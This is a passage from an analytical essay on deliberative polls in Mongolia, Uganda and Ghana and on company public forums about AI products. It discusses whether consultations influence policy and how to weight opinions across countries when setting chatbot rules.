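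The amendments also partly suited the ruling People's Party. East Asia Forum's *Preserving the political status quo in Mongolia* (2020) explains that they shifted power slightly from the president to the prime minister when the party controlled parliament and a Democrat was president. Public opinion and the party's interests both favored this shift, so it can't show which of them mattered. There is better evidence that the poll influenced how the president is elected, because the party gave up a proposal that participants disliked.

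One of the 2019 reforms allowed no more than four ministers, besides the prime minister, to sit in parliament, so that the government could not dominate such a small chamber. It lasted until August 2022, when the Constitutional Court struck down the limit and the prime minister promptly raised the number from four to thirteen, as Ganbaatar describes. Parliament changed the law on amendment procedure nine days after the ruling and deleted the limit from the constitution the next day. Odonkhuu's *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* mentions no deliberative poll on this change. If there was none, that is a serious weakness, because an ordinary majority can change a law that requires public consultation when consultation is inconvenient.

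### The 2023 poll and what its answers meant

For the second national poll, parliament chose the council more openly. A working group voted in secret on 136 nominees, and the 11 winners included candidates put forward by trade unions, employers and the Academy of Sciences, according to parliament, the State Great Hural (2023). Odonkhuu was one of the 11, so his later criticism comes from a participant. Politicians still had a lot of control. Parliament's committee on state structure helped set up the working group, and the government determined the budget, under a resolution of the State Great Hural (2022).

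The same committee influenced the survey questions. The council had written 57, and the committee recommended asking fewer, rewording some and adding one on a complete revision of the constitution. The final survey had 22.

In May 2023, three and a half months after the poll, parliament enlarged itself from 76 to 126 members and adopted a mixed electoral system, in which 78 members are elected by majority vote and 48 by proportional representation. The Deliberative Democracy Lab says the poll provided "a clear basis" for both changes, because 82 percent of participants supported a larger parliament and 71 percent a mixed system.

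Odonkhuu disputes this reading. He says participants supported increasing parliament's capacity to represent citizens. The authorities interpreted this as a call for more members, but in his view it could also mean electing more women and young people, reducing the influence of money or letting Mongolians abroad vote. He reports that most participants opposed frequent changes to the constitution and wanted parliament to finish implementing the 2019 amendments. At the time, parliament had not passed 15 of the 30 laws the amendments required.

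The percentages also leave out everyone who was neutral or had no opinion. If that was a fifth of participants, the 71 percent in favour of a mixed system would be 57 percent of the whole sample (0.71 × 0.8).

The reform may still have been a good one, even if participants did not give it a mandate. Parliament held further meetings, attended by more than 62,000 people, and settled on fewer than the 152 members it had originally planned. Before the 2024 election, most people who spoke to international observers from ODIHR viewed the new system positively, though some expected the largest parties to benefit most.

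FES Asia's *Key concerns of Mongolian public revealed by deliberative democracy event* (2023) reports that participants also asked for the right to demonstrate without permission, more open party finances, and an independent and professional board for the national wealth fund. Parliament passed a new law on political parties that July, and Odonkhuu expected it to improve party financing. He regretted that the government had dropped clauses to make the Constitutional Court more independent.

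Because of the legal duty, parliament consulted a random sample of citizens before its two largest recent reforms, and critics could compare the published results with what politicians did. But politicians could still choose the themes, reinterpret vague answers or ignore clear ones. One remedy would be for the council to publish, before each poll, the exact amendment each question refers to.

Mongolia's parliament may soon have another reform to consider. President Khurelsukh called for constitutional reform before resigning in November 2026 amid corruption allegations, according to Euronews' *Mongolia heads for snap presidential vote amid reform calls* (2026). Xinhua's *Mongolia sets Feb. 25 for snap presidential election* (2026) reports that the election to replace him is on 25 February 2027.

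### Uganda and Ghana, where officials had no duty to act

The organisers in Uganda and Tamale gave their results to officials who had no duty to act on them. In Uganda, district officials were reportedly receptive to the case for village clinics and small schools. In Tamale, the organisers used the results to recommend a particular toilet to local authorities. Neither fact shows that the polls led anyone to build clinics, schools or toilets. Because the officials also had no duty to explain what they did, it is very hard to trace what became of the proposals on rezoning, schools, clinics and sanitation.

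Participants in the 2014 Bududa poll doubted that the government would compensate people it moved, and later events have supported their doubts. In November 2024, landslides killed at least 28 people in Bulambuli, another district on Mount Elgon. The government evacuated thousands of people and promised 10 million shillings (about $2,800) each in compensation. Nearly nine months later, hundreds were still waiting for the money, according to allAfrica's *To Stay or Go?*, and a local official thought it might take another year.

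About 1,800 of those evacuated went to a camp at Bunambutye, on the hot plain below. One woman shared a tent with more than 90 people. Men and women slept in separate parts of the camp, and dozens of people shared each set of toilets. A worker for a local farming cooperative estimated that 60 percent of people had gone back up the mountain, where the soil is fertile and they can grow their own food. Some had returned even after receiving compensation. Others stayed in the camp because they feared another landslide.

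The report does not mention the 2014 polls, which did not include Bulambuli, so it can't show whether the polls changed policy in Bududa. But the obstacles are very similar to those residents described ten years earlier. If the government had taken their doubts seriously, it would have had the money ready before it moved anyone. Since 2022, a Dutch-led project in Bududa has helped farmers dig trenches and plant trees that slow the water on the slopes. This suits people who want to stay, but it cannot prevent the largest landslides, and officials in Bulambuli still consider resettlement the safest option.

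Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke (2026), in *Deliberative Democracy in Africa*, say that a basic problem for deliberative exercises across the continent is the lack of laws requiring governments to implement the results. They also cite surveys in which Africans contact local councillors less, and participate less in politics generally, where leaders seem unresponsive. The surveys don't prove that unresponsive leaders cause this, since councillors may also pay more attention where people are already active. Still, organisers who hold a second poll in Bududa should not count on 91 percent attendance if the first made no visible difference.

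### What companies say their forums changed

Meta says that its Community Forums inform its products and policies, and promises to publish updates on their effects. On its overview page, last updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change. The 2022 forum on bullying in virtual worlds "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that detects speech automatically in public spaces on its Horizon platform. The page also lists the three forums on generative AI and AI agents, but no changes that resulted from them. Meta says that forums often deal with long-term questions and that the results can influence many decisions over time.

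That explanation is reasonable, since product teams draw on many kinds of evidence, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test. Stanford's lab publishes the survey results, so outsiders can see what participants wanted and that mute assist exists. They can't tell whether Meta would have built it without the forum unless they know what the company was planning beforehand.

The Industry-Wide Forum's results are even harder to follow up on, because a commitment by one of its six corporate partners would not bind the others. If participants want agents to ask for approval before spending money, each company can reasonably say it has taken note and wait for the others to act first. OpenAI explained how it had handled the proposals from its 2025 exercise, which gave outsiders more to examine, but its participants had not deliberated.

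One complaint is that company forums with no power over the decision are just data collection. The company learns what people will accept, gains credit for consulting them and gives up nothing. This is partly true. One of Meta's two guiding questions for the Industry-Wide Forum was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?", which a market researcher could have asked. But companies rarely publish their market research, whereas regulators, journalists and rival companies can read these forums' results and quote them against the sponsor.

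If a forum had the final say, a few hundred Indians and Americans would be making rules for people all over the world who had not chosen them and could not remove them. Some democratic theorists object to binding mini-publics for much the same reason. Participants may also ask for something illegal or technically impossible.

A duty to respond would avoid both problems. Before a forum begins, the company would publish its current policy on each question and say what result would lead it to reconsider. Like the mayor of Ulaanbaatar, it would make its promise before it knew what people wanted. Within six months, it would report whether it had changed its policy in response to each proposal, and why. An outside auditor with access to internal plans could check that the company was not taking credit for changes it had already planned.

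### How to combine countries that disagree

Suppose a developer asks whether a chatbot may act as a romantic partner. In one country 60 percent of people say yes, and in another, 30 percent. The first country has four times as many people. If the two countries count equally, support is:

(60 + 30) ÷ 2 = 45%

If every person counts equally, it is:

(4 × 60 + 30) ÷ 5 = 54%

A developer that follows the majority would forbid the behaviour in the first case and allow it in the second, although nobody has changed their mind. With these levels of support, the result reverses once the larger country has more than two-thirds of the weight.

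Counting people equally means that nobody's opinion matters less because they live in a big country. Counting countries equally stops two or three very populous ones from deciding everything, and treats each country as a community with its own laws and customs. Some scholars have proposed that international bodies compromise by weighting each country by the square root of its population. Under that rule, the larger country here would count twice as much as the smaller one, and support would be exactly 50 percent, leaving the developer with a tie.

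A company might prefer to weight countries by their number of users. If a quarter of people in the larger country and everyone in the smaller one used the chatbot, the two would have equal numbers of users, and support would be 45 percent again. This fits Meta's aim of representing its users, but it gives less weight to places where few people are online.

If developers pool all the participants without choosing a weighting, each country counts according to how many people the organisers happened to recruit there. The forum on AI glasses had more Americans than Indians, although India has about four times as many people as the United States.

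Before that forum's participants deliberated, the choice of weights determined whether a majority wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public. Support was 64.9 percent among the Indian participants and 31.6 percent among the Americans, which comes to 48 percent with the countries weighted equally and 58 percent with India counting four times as much. After deliberation, support had risen in both countries and the combined figures were 57 and 67 percent, so there was a majority with either set of weights.

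Weighting by population also magnifies any error in the largest country's sample. If Indian participants tended to agree with whatever a question proposed, or if the sample missed most rural Indians, that error would count four times as much as a similar one in the American data. With 250 randomly chosen participants in each of the two imaginary countries, sampling error would also give the population-weighted result of 54 percent a margin of about 5 points, so the developer could not be confident that there was a majority.

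No formula can settle which weighting is fair, but the developer should at least choose one before seeing the results and publish the figures for each country so that others can try a different weighting. It could also ask participants whether people in another country should be free to have a different rule, since someone who dislikes romantic chatbots may be happy for people elsewhere to have them.

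### One rule, national rules or a choice for each user

Combining countries' results is only necessary if everyone must have the same rule. A single rule is easy to explain and easy for outsiders to check. It also protects people equally wherever they live, which matters most where their own government does not. But many people will live under a rule they reject. In the example, allowing romantic chatbots everywhere would overrule 46 percent of the combined population, and forbidding them would overrule the other 54 percent.

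If each country had the rule its majority preferred, the larger country would allow romantic chatbots, the smaller would forbid them, and only 38 percent of people would be overruled. National rules also let a developer take account of local law and custom. But they require a good sample from every country. These exercises have hardly included low-income countries, so a developer would have to guess what people there want or copy another country's rule.

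National rules can also treat minorities badly. In the larger country, 40 percent of people would not get what they wanted, and they might be concentrated in one region or religion. The average rating of a dyke in Nsanje hid strong disagreement between two communities, and a national average can hide disagreement on a much larger scale. A forum of 250 people would include only about 12 from a minority making up 5 percent of the population, too few to show what its members think. Organisers could recruit extra people from the minority, report their answers separately and weight them back to their share of the population in the national result.

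Governments may also take advantage of national rules. Even in Mongolia, a democracy with competitive elections, the ruling party appointed the people who ran the 2017 poll. A less democratic government could insist on helping with the agenda, then present the result as the will of the people and demand that the chatbot comply.

The developer could instead let each user choose within a range. In principle, nobody would then be overruled on a matter that affects only them. For example, an adult could turn on a romantic chatbot feature while a neighbour who disapproves leaves it off. Participants in the 2024 forum wanted this kind of choice over what an agent remembers about them.

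User choice works much less well when other people bear the consequences, as bystanders do when someone wears AI glasses. It also helps people less if they cannot read the settings or if they share a phone. If a husband controls the family's only phone, he may choose what the chatbot tells his wife about divorce. Many people never change the settings, so the developer still has to pick a default, and the question of whose opinion should decide it remains.

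The best arrangement is probably for users to control what mainly affects themselves, with defaults based on considered opinion in their country, and for developers to set a common rule where an AI system affects other people. Developers should ask those people, as well as users, what the rule should be.

Some protections should not depend on majority support. If 80 percent of participants in a country wanted a chatbot to hide from widows what the law says about their land, the developer should still refuse. Human rights treaties are a sensible starting point for listing these protections because most governments have accepted them, at least formally. But the treaties are too general to settle every case, so the public could usefully deliberate about how to apply a right without voting on whether people should have it.

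A protection of this kind is only as strong as the rules for changing it. Mongolia requires three-quarters of parliament to approve a constitutional amendment, but in 2016 the People's Party won 85 percent of the seats with 45 percent of the vote, so it could meet that requirement alone. An AI company can usually rewrite its model's rules without asking anyone outside the company. It could make the basic protections harder to remove by announcing changes to them months in advance and letting an independent body delay those changes.
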